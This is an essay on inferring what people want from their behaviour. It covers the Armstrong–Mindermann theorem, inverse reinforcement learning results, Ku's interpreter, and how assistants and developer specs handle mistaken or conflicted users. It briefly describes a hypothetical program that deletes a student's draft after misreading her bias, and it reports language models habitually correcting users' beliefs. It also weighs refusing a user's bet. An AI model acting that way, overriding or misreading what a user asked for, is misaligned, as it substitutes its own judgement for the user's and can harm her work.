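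For a tiny example, suppose a user only ever faces two choices. Offered a cheap ticket or a dear one, she takes the cheap one, and offered a window seat or an aisle seat, she takes the window. At least three kinds of person would do this:

| Person | Reward for what she chose | Reward for what she turned down | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
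| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks the cheap ticket and the window, whatever the rewards |

An assistant booking for the rational person should get her a cheap ticket and a window seat. For the anti-rational person it should get an expensive ticket and an aisle seat, and for the person who wants nothing it could book anything. The table also assumes that price and seat position are the differences the traveller cares about, which is the problem Broome raised about Maurice's holidays. However absurd the anti-rational person may sound, she raises the same difficulty as Davidson's woman at the light switch, whose action stayed the same when both her belief and her desire were reversed.

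Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

The assistant can't avoid the problem by playing safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and his co-authors, which says that for every policy the assistant could follow, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose one ticket is worth 1 to the user and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it buys the cheap one, it may do worse than the best choice by 2. If it tosses a coin, it does worse by 1 on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller average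 shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and we might hope that this would rule out the stranger people in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. With *c* for some small number of symbols, their argument is roughly:

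1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + *c*.
2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. It can give reward 1 to whatever she does, for example, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. So K(any of these pairs) ≤ K(π) + *c*.
3. So each of these pairs is at most 2*c* longer than the simplest pair that fits.

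Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because they copy the person's behaviour into her planner or her reward function. Under the "rational" pair, nobody makes mistakes, so someone who leaves her umbrella on the train must have wanted to leave it there.

The true pair also has a reversed version, which combines the opposite of what the user really wants with a planner that does with each reward function what her real planner would do with the opposite one. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, and describing them takes hardly any extra code. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

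The argument depends on a programming language in which these operations take little code. In a language where the program "0" stood for the true pair, choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer, but we would have to know the true pair to design such a language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because the true planner would have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds when the question is reworded, so separating wants from biases seems to take information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but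 the main point doesn't depend on it, because the upside-down pair is about as simple as the true one either way.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting the time a program takes to run still ranks degenerate pairs near the top. Asking only for a simple reward function favours the pair in which the person wants nothing, and asking only for a simple planner favours the pair in which she wants to do whatever she does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but probably not a mixture that copies half of her behaviour into each.

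### Learning biases and rewards together

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), the computer scientist Rohin Shah (not the philosopher Nishi Shah), Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumes she is rational apart from random slips can't determine whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. A program with the wrong bias built in might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

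The researchers simulated people moving around a grid with rewards on seven squares. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to giving in to nearby temptations. A neural network had to work out how each person planned and what they wanted. They scored the network by how much of the available reward someone would collect by pursuing the rewards it had inferred.

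The network scored 86 per cent on average when it started out as a model of a rational planner and then adjusted to the data. Assuming perfect rationality throughout scored 67 per cent, and assuming rationality with random slips scored 80. When the network started without any assumption of rationality, it scored under 3 per cent, but this version was the best at predicting what people would do. It predicted 72 per cent of a rational person's moves on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from rationality. So a program can get better at predicting people while learning almost nothing about what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

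Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always. In the simplest version,

ln [P(*a*) / P(*b*)] = β [R(*a*) − R(*b*)],

where P is the probability of choosing an option and β measures how rational the person is. If a user takes the cheap ticket 73 times in a hundred and the dear one 27 times, the left-hand side is about 1. This fits someone with β = 1 who values the cheap ticket 1 more than the dear one. It also fits someone with β = 2 who values it half as much more, and someone with β = −1 who values it 1 *less*. Her choices determine only the product.

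Researchers therefore need a value for β. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), some fix it in advance and others estimate it together with the reward. In that paper, β is high for the features the robot has told a person to attend to, and low for the rest. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training language models on people's judgements of their answers, lets rationality depend on the particular answer as well as the situation.

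Random mistakes help an observer infer what someone wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone still learning to choose well, whose average losses shrink towards zero. In general, an observer can learn only which action she prefers in each situation, because she may never show how much worse she thinks the others are. If she is noisily rational, an observer can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visits each situation. But being noisily rational in this exact sense requires knowing the value of every option perfectly and then choosing partly at random, and people don't make mistakes that way.

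Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains under three standard models of behaviour, and how far real behaviour may depart from each before the inferences go wrong. They don't expect anyone to build an error-free model of human choice, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to people whose impatience is inconsistent. Such a person would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when day 30 comes she takes the $100 rather than wait another day for $110.

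Another approach combines several imperfect people. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, declare a limit ε for each person and keep only the reward functions on which

(the most anyone could get) − (what this person gets) ≤ ε.

Each new person observed can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. Under certain conditions, the set narrows towards those that would make an ideal person's behaviour best, even if nobody observed came close to ideal. A tight enough limit on how far people fall short of the best behaviour excludes the reading that they want the opposite of what they seem to want, since they would then be doing terribly. But the researchers have to supply that limit. A reward function that values every action equally always remains, because nobody can fall short by that standard. It describes the person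 who wants nothing, and Kim and colleagues need further steps to exclude it.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether intervening helps reveal what a user wants. Suppose two restaurants please a user on 60 and 20 per cent of her visits, but she remembers half of her disappointing meals as good ones. They then seem to please her 80 and 60 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). If she learns from experience in the way the paper assumes, she chooses between them exactly as an unbiased user would if they really pleased her that often. Someone who sees only her choices can therefore only guess whether she is biased.

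The observer may do better by making one restaurant serve the user a run of bad meals. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues proved that a finite number of bad meals is enough to tell these two users apart with as little error as one likes, provided that the biased user was initially confident enough in the restaurant. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. For instance, a user who sometimes overlooks a good meal but never mistakes a bad one for good sees a run of bad meals just as an unbiased user does. Nobody yet knows whether confirmation bias can be detected without interfering.

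This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows what the user would do after any number of bad meals. The test works because the observer is choosing between only two planners, both of which pursue good meals.

Assuming that people are rational often works well enough. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists developed separately for inferring preferences, and find that both fields start from this assumption. In the largest published application they know of, researchers at Google used data from 110 million trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust describe as a basic challenge for both fields.

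### What the result shows about norms

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires "normative assumptions". They mean assumptions that nobody can deduce from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Their conclusion could mean that an observer needs assumptions about how people's wants lead to their actions, that these assumptions are themselves norms, or that preferences are normative by nature.

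The theorem firmly supports the claim about what an observer needs, as long as the observer has only behaviour to go on. The experiments by Shah and colleagues illustrate that claim. Each later method also relies on an assumption of this kind, whether it is a value for β, a declared limit or a short list of possible planners.

The assumptions need not be norms. The length of a tree's shadow depends on the tree's height and the angle of the sun, so we can't work out the height from the shadow alone. We have to assume something about the sun's angle, but not about what it *ought* to be. Similarly, the assumption that a person usually does what gets her what she wants may simply describe how her mind works.

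An observer can infer what a person wants without assuming that she is rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards beyond it. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that she is an optimist learns more about what she wants than he would from a rational person. His account of her has to be right, but calling her an optimist only describes how she plans, without recommending anything.

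Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's law, treating a person's reward function as the "ought" and her behaviour as the "is". But what a user wants is also a fact about her. The step from "is" to "ought" comes only after the assistant has worked out what she wants, when it moves from "she wants the cheap ticket" to "the assistant ought to buy it".

Their better argument is that people's judgements of rationality vary with culture and with how the question is worded. If the right way to separate a person's wants from her biases is the one that fits these judgements, then standards of rationality do help to select it. But the theorem doesn't establish that fitting these judgements is what makes a separation right.

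To reach the conclusion that preferences are norm-laden in themselves, we would need something like this:

1. A person's behaviour doesn't settle what she wants.
2. No other non-normative fact about her settles it either.
3. There is nevertheless a fact about what she wants.
4. So what she wants depends partly on norms.

The theorem supports only the first premise. Davidson might have rejected the third in some cases, since he expected that several interpretations of a person could be equally acceptable. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that counts against the second. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Judging by the cards alone, she will probably win, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have four tens. She calls, which fits two exactly opposite desires. She may want to win his money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing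 and be judging by his confidence.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. So we can use facts about what goes on inside someone to choose between reward functions when an action doesn't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning, and the variables in a brain have no labels. The interpreter's problem therefore remains, though there is much more evidence to work with than behaviour provides.

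### Ku's interpreter with a complete brain

The philosopher June Ku has tried to say exactly how an interpreter could use all of that evidence. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, posted in 2019, introduces a computer program that assigns beliefs and values to a human brain. The program needs unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, so nobody can run it on a real person. Ku presents it as an exact statement of what an AI system should try to approximate.

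The program looks for the decision algorithm that a brain is carrying out. As *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains, the algorithm has to match the brain's inner workings. If we let the brain run for a moment and then translate its state into beliefs and values, we must get the same result as if we had translated first and then run the algorithm. Among the algorithms that match, the program prefers one that

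- gives a short description of how the brain works,
- has probabilistically coherent beliefs,
- chooses suitable means to its ends, and
- explains as much as possible.

So this approach uses rationality as a test for choosing between interpretations, much as Davidson uses charity. Ku's summary of the method includes the phrase "maximizing charity".

These conditions deal with some of the degenerate pairs. The program would avoid reading a user as anti-rational, because she would then be choosing the worst means to her ends. The requirement to explain as much as possible seems to exclude the reading that she wants nothing. The reading that she wants to do exactly what she does is harder to exclude, because it makes her perfectly rational, and interpreting her charitably leads to that reading. Only the match with the brain can exclude it. If her brain represents prices and compares them, an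 algorithm with a separate reward for each thing she does would be a poor match. Ku therefore adds evidence and assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, but doesn't refute them.

An anti-normativist could accept this part of the proposal. Ku holds that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the role that the conditions specify. The conditions require a brain to fit a pattern, but they don't include the claim that the person ought to fit it.

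Rationality enters again when the program sets the AI system's goal. The program bases this goal on simulations of many ways a person might develop, not on what she wants now. It gives more weight to those in which she changes her values by her own standards for deciding what to value, and less to those in which noise or bias changes them. A reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku, who mostly doesn't believe in norms that apply to all agents, answers that a change counts as a distortion only if the person's own higher-order standards didn't lead to it. This makes the standard personal to the user, but the program has to find her higher-order standards in her brain in the same way as her other attitudes. If charity leads it to credit her with the wrong ones, it will also misjudge which of her changes are distortions.

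## Users who are mistaken or inconsistent, 2024 to 2026

Nobody can run Ku's program on a real person, but AI assistants already act for people with false beliefs or conflicting desires. If the dispute about normativism matters in practice, it should matter in these cases, because these people's attitudes are not as normativists think they ought to be.

### The wrong day again

The traveller asks for the cheapest train on Thursday that arrives before ten. The assistant can see her invitation, which lists the meeting for Wednesday.

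Suppose a user asks an assistant for a Thursday ticket to a meeting, but the invitation gives a different day. An anti-normativist would say that she wants to travel on Thursday only because she wants to attend the meeting and believes it is on Thursday. A Thursday ticket would give her what she asked for but frustrate the want behind it. A normativist would add that her belief is incorrect and that she ought to give it up, but that norm applies to her and doesn't tell the assistant what to do. On both views, the assistant should care about the mistake because she will otherwise miss her meeting. It should tell her the day on the invitation and ask which day she wants, since the assistant may be the one who is wrong, for instance if the organiser has moved the meeting by phone.

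To help a mistaken user, an assistant has to recognize that the user holds a false belief. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 language models. The models were less likely to acknowledge a user's first-person belief ("I believe that…") when it was false than when it was true. The average drop was 38.6 per cent for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and 34.3 per cent for GPT-4o and later models. They tended to correct the user's facts instead.

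The newer models had much less trouble with other people's false beliefs. When the question was about what Mary believes, their accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for the older models. Their average accuracy at checking facts was about 91 per cent for both true and false statements. So they could apparently tell that a statement was false and that someone believed it. The most likely explanation for their failure with users is that they habitually correct users, which developers may have trained them to do.

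Failing to register that a user has a false belief is a mistake whichever theory of belief is right, since a belief that violates the truth norm is still a belief. It can also have practical consequences. An assistant can help a traveller by telling her that her meeting is on Wednesday, but if it doesn't register that she thought it was on Thursday, it may not realize that she has probably booked her hotel for the wrong night too.

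These figures describe an earlier generation of models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Current models may do better or worse.

### Two instructions that conflict

Suppose the traveller now has the right day. She tells the assistant to get her there before ten and to spend no more than £40, but the only train that arrives before ten costs £95. If she doesn't know this, her intentions are not irrational, because Bratman's requirement of consistency depends on what she believes she can do. The assistant should tell her the fare.

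If she hears about the fare and still insists on both, she is irrational by Bratman's standard. A normativist can say that she ought to give up one of her intentions. But the requirement has wide scope, so it doesn't settle which one, and the assistant can't use it to choose a ticket. An anti-normativist would look for the stronger desire, perhaps by checking whether she has previously paid extra to be on time. But she may not have a stronger desire, just as the person choosing between nursing and carpentry had no preference.

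A follower of Davidson might doubt that she really intends both, and suspect that the £40 was only a hope. An anti-normativist could suspect the same, because intentions normally lead people to rule out options that conflict with them.

Whether to ask her again depends on how likely the assistant is to guess wrong. Let *q* be the probability that she would choose the punctual train if she had to choose, *L* the cost to her of getting the wrong ticket, whichever it is, and *c* the nuisance of another question. The better guess is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, so asking is worthwhile if

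*c* < min(*q*, 1 − *q*) × *L*.

If the assistant's guess has a probability *q* of 0.8 of being right and the wrong ticket would cost her the equivalent of £50, guessing costs her £10 on average, so the assistant should ask unless the question would bother her more than losing £10 would. Both sides can use this formula because it requires only a prediction of what she would choose, whether her answer would reveal a preference she already had or create one.

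OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also has rules for conflicting instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This order would settle a case in which a travel company forbids fares above £40 and its customer asks for the £95 train. But because it ranks one person's instructions above another's, it doesn't help to resolve the traveller's conflict with herself.

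### Wanting what one thinks is bad

A woman has told her assistant that betting is ruining her and that she wants to stop. One night she asks it to put £50 on a football match. She hasn't changed her mind, and she says when she asks that the bet will be bad for her.

An anti-normativist would say that she wants to bet and also wants to stop, so the assistant can't do everything she wants. A normativist who thinks that desires ought to be for something good would add that her desire to bet is mistaken and that she ought not to have it. But a mistaken desire is still a desire, just as a false belief is still a belief. The normativist should therefore still accept that she really wants to bet, and that an assistant that refuses frustrates that desire even if it serves her desire to stop.

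Whether the assistant ought to refuse is a moral question. Betting harms her, but she has a right to run her own life. If she had asked the assistant last week to refuse any bets, that would also be some reason to refuse. These moral reasons apply to the assistant or its developer, and they can vary independently of any norms on her attitudes. If the stake were 10p, her wants would conflict just as much, but there would be hardly any moral reason to refuse. The man who plans to poison his uncle may have coherent plans, but an assistant still ought not to order the poison.

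Normativists and their opponents can agree that the assistant should remind the user of what she said and ask whether she wants to go ahead. If she does, they may disagree about what it should do next, but that disagreement is about paternalism, and two normativists could have it too.

A normativist might have the assistant aim at what the user would want if her attitudes were as they ought to be. An anti-normativist can choose a similar target, such as Ku's, which corrects a person's wants only by her own standards. So the choice between a user's actual wants and improved ones doesn't depend on whether wants are normative by nature.

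### How developers describe the target

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. According to Newsroom America, a new subsection covers using conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people intend and prefer, which treats what people want as a fact to find out.

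Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it later, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

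The user is corrected here by the standard of her own reflection, which only she can apply. This works well for the traveller, who would change her request as soon as she read the invitation. It helps less with the bet, because the woman has already reflected and knows everything the assistant could tell her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This complaint seems to apply to the angry email, since few people would object to being cautioned before sending one.

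Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to users' underlying goals and unstated standards. These goals and standards are again facts about the user. A user who asks for help with the flow of her essay probably doesn't want a new argument, even if she doesn't say so. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which corrects the person by her own standard.

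Claude is also supposed to care about people's long-term wellbeing. This differs from both their actual and their corrected wants, because someone may not care about her own wellbeing, even on reflection. Anthropic weighs wellbeing against autonomy, and when a legal activity endangers only the person who asks for help with it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her choice. If betting counts as such an activity, Claude should probably voice its concern and then place the bet. Because Anthropic is balancing two values here, it doesn't need to claim that she wants something other than what she asked for.

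OpenAI similarly separates refusals from interpretation. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) described a direct conflict between empowering users and preventing harm when someone asks for help with self-harm or violence. The model was to obey instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. A model that refuses on these grounds can admit that it is not doing what the user wants.

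Some limits on what a model does for its users are there for reasons other than morality. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists maintaining the company's licence to operate as one of three goals. A rule that served only this goal would protect OpenAI, and nobody would infer it from the nature of desire.

All these documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

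### Replacing preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued that an AI system shouldn't take people's preferences as its target at all. Their argument has three parts:

1. Preferences leave out much of what people value. They rank options without recording why, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale.
2. Decision theory doesn't make up for this. Rational people need not maximize expected utility, and the theory has nothing to say about which preferences are acceptable.
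3. So AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected should negotiate these standards and agree on them.

This would give the assistant a way to deal with the bet. People might agree that a good assistant, like a good secretary, reminds its user of a resolution she has told it about and then respects her decision. The standard applies to the assistant's work and requires no view about what she really wants, so an anti-normativist about desire can accept the whole proposal.

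A defender of preferences could reply that people will negotiate based on what they want, so preferences still determine the standards indirectly. The assistant would also still have to work out what its users want, because any plausible standard for an assistant includes serving their wishes. These points limit how far the proposal can replace preferences, but they don't refute it.

Real negotiation among everyone affected would also be slow and expensive. In 2025 Sydney Levine, Zhi-Xuan and others suggested that AI systems could use rules of thumb to approximate the agreements that rational people would reach. But developers then need a view of what rational people would agree to, so they again rely on a standard that nobody has negotiated.

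In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used people's stated reasons to try to recover some of what preferences leave out. They started from an earlier method that infers general principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. However, different principles can explain the same choice. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both answers politely ask what this means. One person preferred the longer answer, explaining that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Without that explanation, it would be natural to infer that she values detail.

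The researchers used a language model to turn explanations like hers into principles, grouped similar principles together and summarized each group. They then scored each principle by how well it predicted people's choices:

score = correct predictions / (choices to which the principle is relevant + 9).

The added 9 lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all 9 cases where it applies scores 0.5, while one that is right in 90 cases out of 100 scores about 0.83. Half of the ten principles came from this procedure. The other half came from a survey in which people wrote down the values AI should follow, because principles that models already obey or that concern rare dangers seldom come up in ordinary choices.

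In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the resulting set of principles to a set from the earlier method, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated it higher and 2 rated it lower. But another 50 people, who rated principles one at a time, showed no significant preference for the principles in either set. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a set of principles as a whole. They also trained a small model on each set and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of answers from the model trained on the new set and 37 per cent of answers from the other model.

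Unlike the old set, the new one used both stated reasons and the general values from the survey, so these results are weaker evidence for the value of stated reasons than they may seem. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new set, and those themes were much more common in the survey than in the reasons people gave for their choices. So the general values may account for most of the difference. A comparison with a set based on reasons alone would help settle this.

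Bell and colleagues also accept that several sets of principles may fit the data equally well, even when the data include people's reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the same problem, but here there is more evidence to narrow down the possible principles. A normativist might see people's readiness to give reasons as a sign that they treat their preferences as open to criticism, while an anti-normativist can treat the same reasons as information about what they care about, as when we ask Maurice whether he minds looking like a coward.

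### Leaving ethics to an aligned system

Some people who think about alignment argue that if we can build an intent-aligned system, we needn't solve metaethics first. They use "metaethics" to mean how to decide which ethical system is correct, whereas philosophers usually use it to mean questions about what moral claims are and what could make them true. Suppose someone gives a highly capable system one command, to do what is ethically good.

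1. The system will try to carry out the command as she intended it.
2. If we asked her straight afterwards what she had intended, she would say that "good" covers considerations she hasn't thought of yet. She would also say that it doesn't favour her friends, and that its meaning wouldn't change if power corrupted her.
3. So if a choice would be clearly wrong in her eyes, it isn't what she intended.
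4. The system will be at least as good as she is at working out what her command involves.
5. So she can leave the remaining ethical questions to the system.

The argument assumes the user means well. Its defenders admit that she may be selfish or short-sighted, that other people may have different ethical views, and that less capable AI systems may have persuaded her of something absurd before she gives the command.

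The traveller's case supports the argument. If we asked her straight after her request, she would say she meant a train that gets her to the meeting. The conflicting instructions are more of a problem, because the woman with the £40 limit would say she intended both. Someone who commands a system to do what is good may likewise intend it both to respect everyone's choices and to prevent all serious suffering. When the system can't do both, her intention doesn't settle which matters more. The system can ask her, but then she has to answer an ethical question herself, or it can apply a standard she never chose.

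The bet casts doubt on the third step, because the woman fully intends something she thinks is a bad idea. A defender can answer that the command in the argument was to do what is *good*, so the system should follow her judgement and not her urge. This is fair, but it protects only users who give that command. An assistant mostly receives ordinary requests, and somebody still has to decide what it should do when a request goes against the user's own judgement.

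The first step also leaves open what she intends. She may intend the system to do whatever is in fact good, whether or not she would ever agree. The system then has to find out whether there are facts about what is good and what they are, so it has to do metaethics in the philosophers' sense too. Or she may intend it to do what she would approve of on reflection. She has then already chosen one way to decide what is good, and other people may reasonably object to it. Either way, the argument gives her a reason to delegate some of the work, but she would still need a way to tell whether the system's answers were right or only persuasive.
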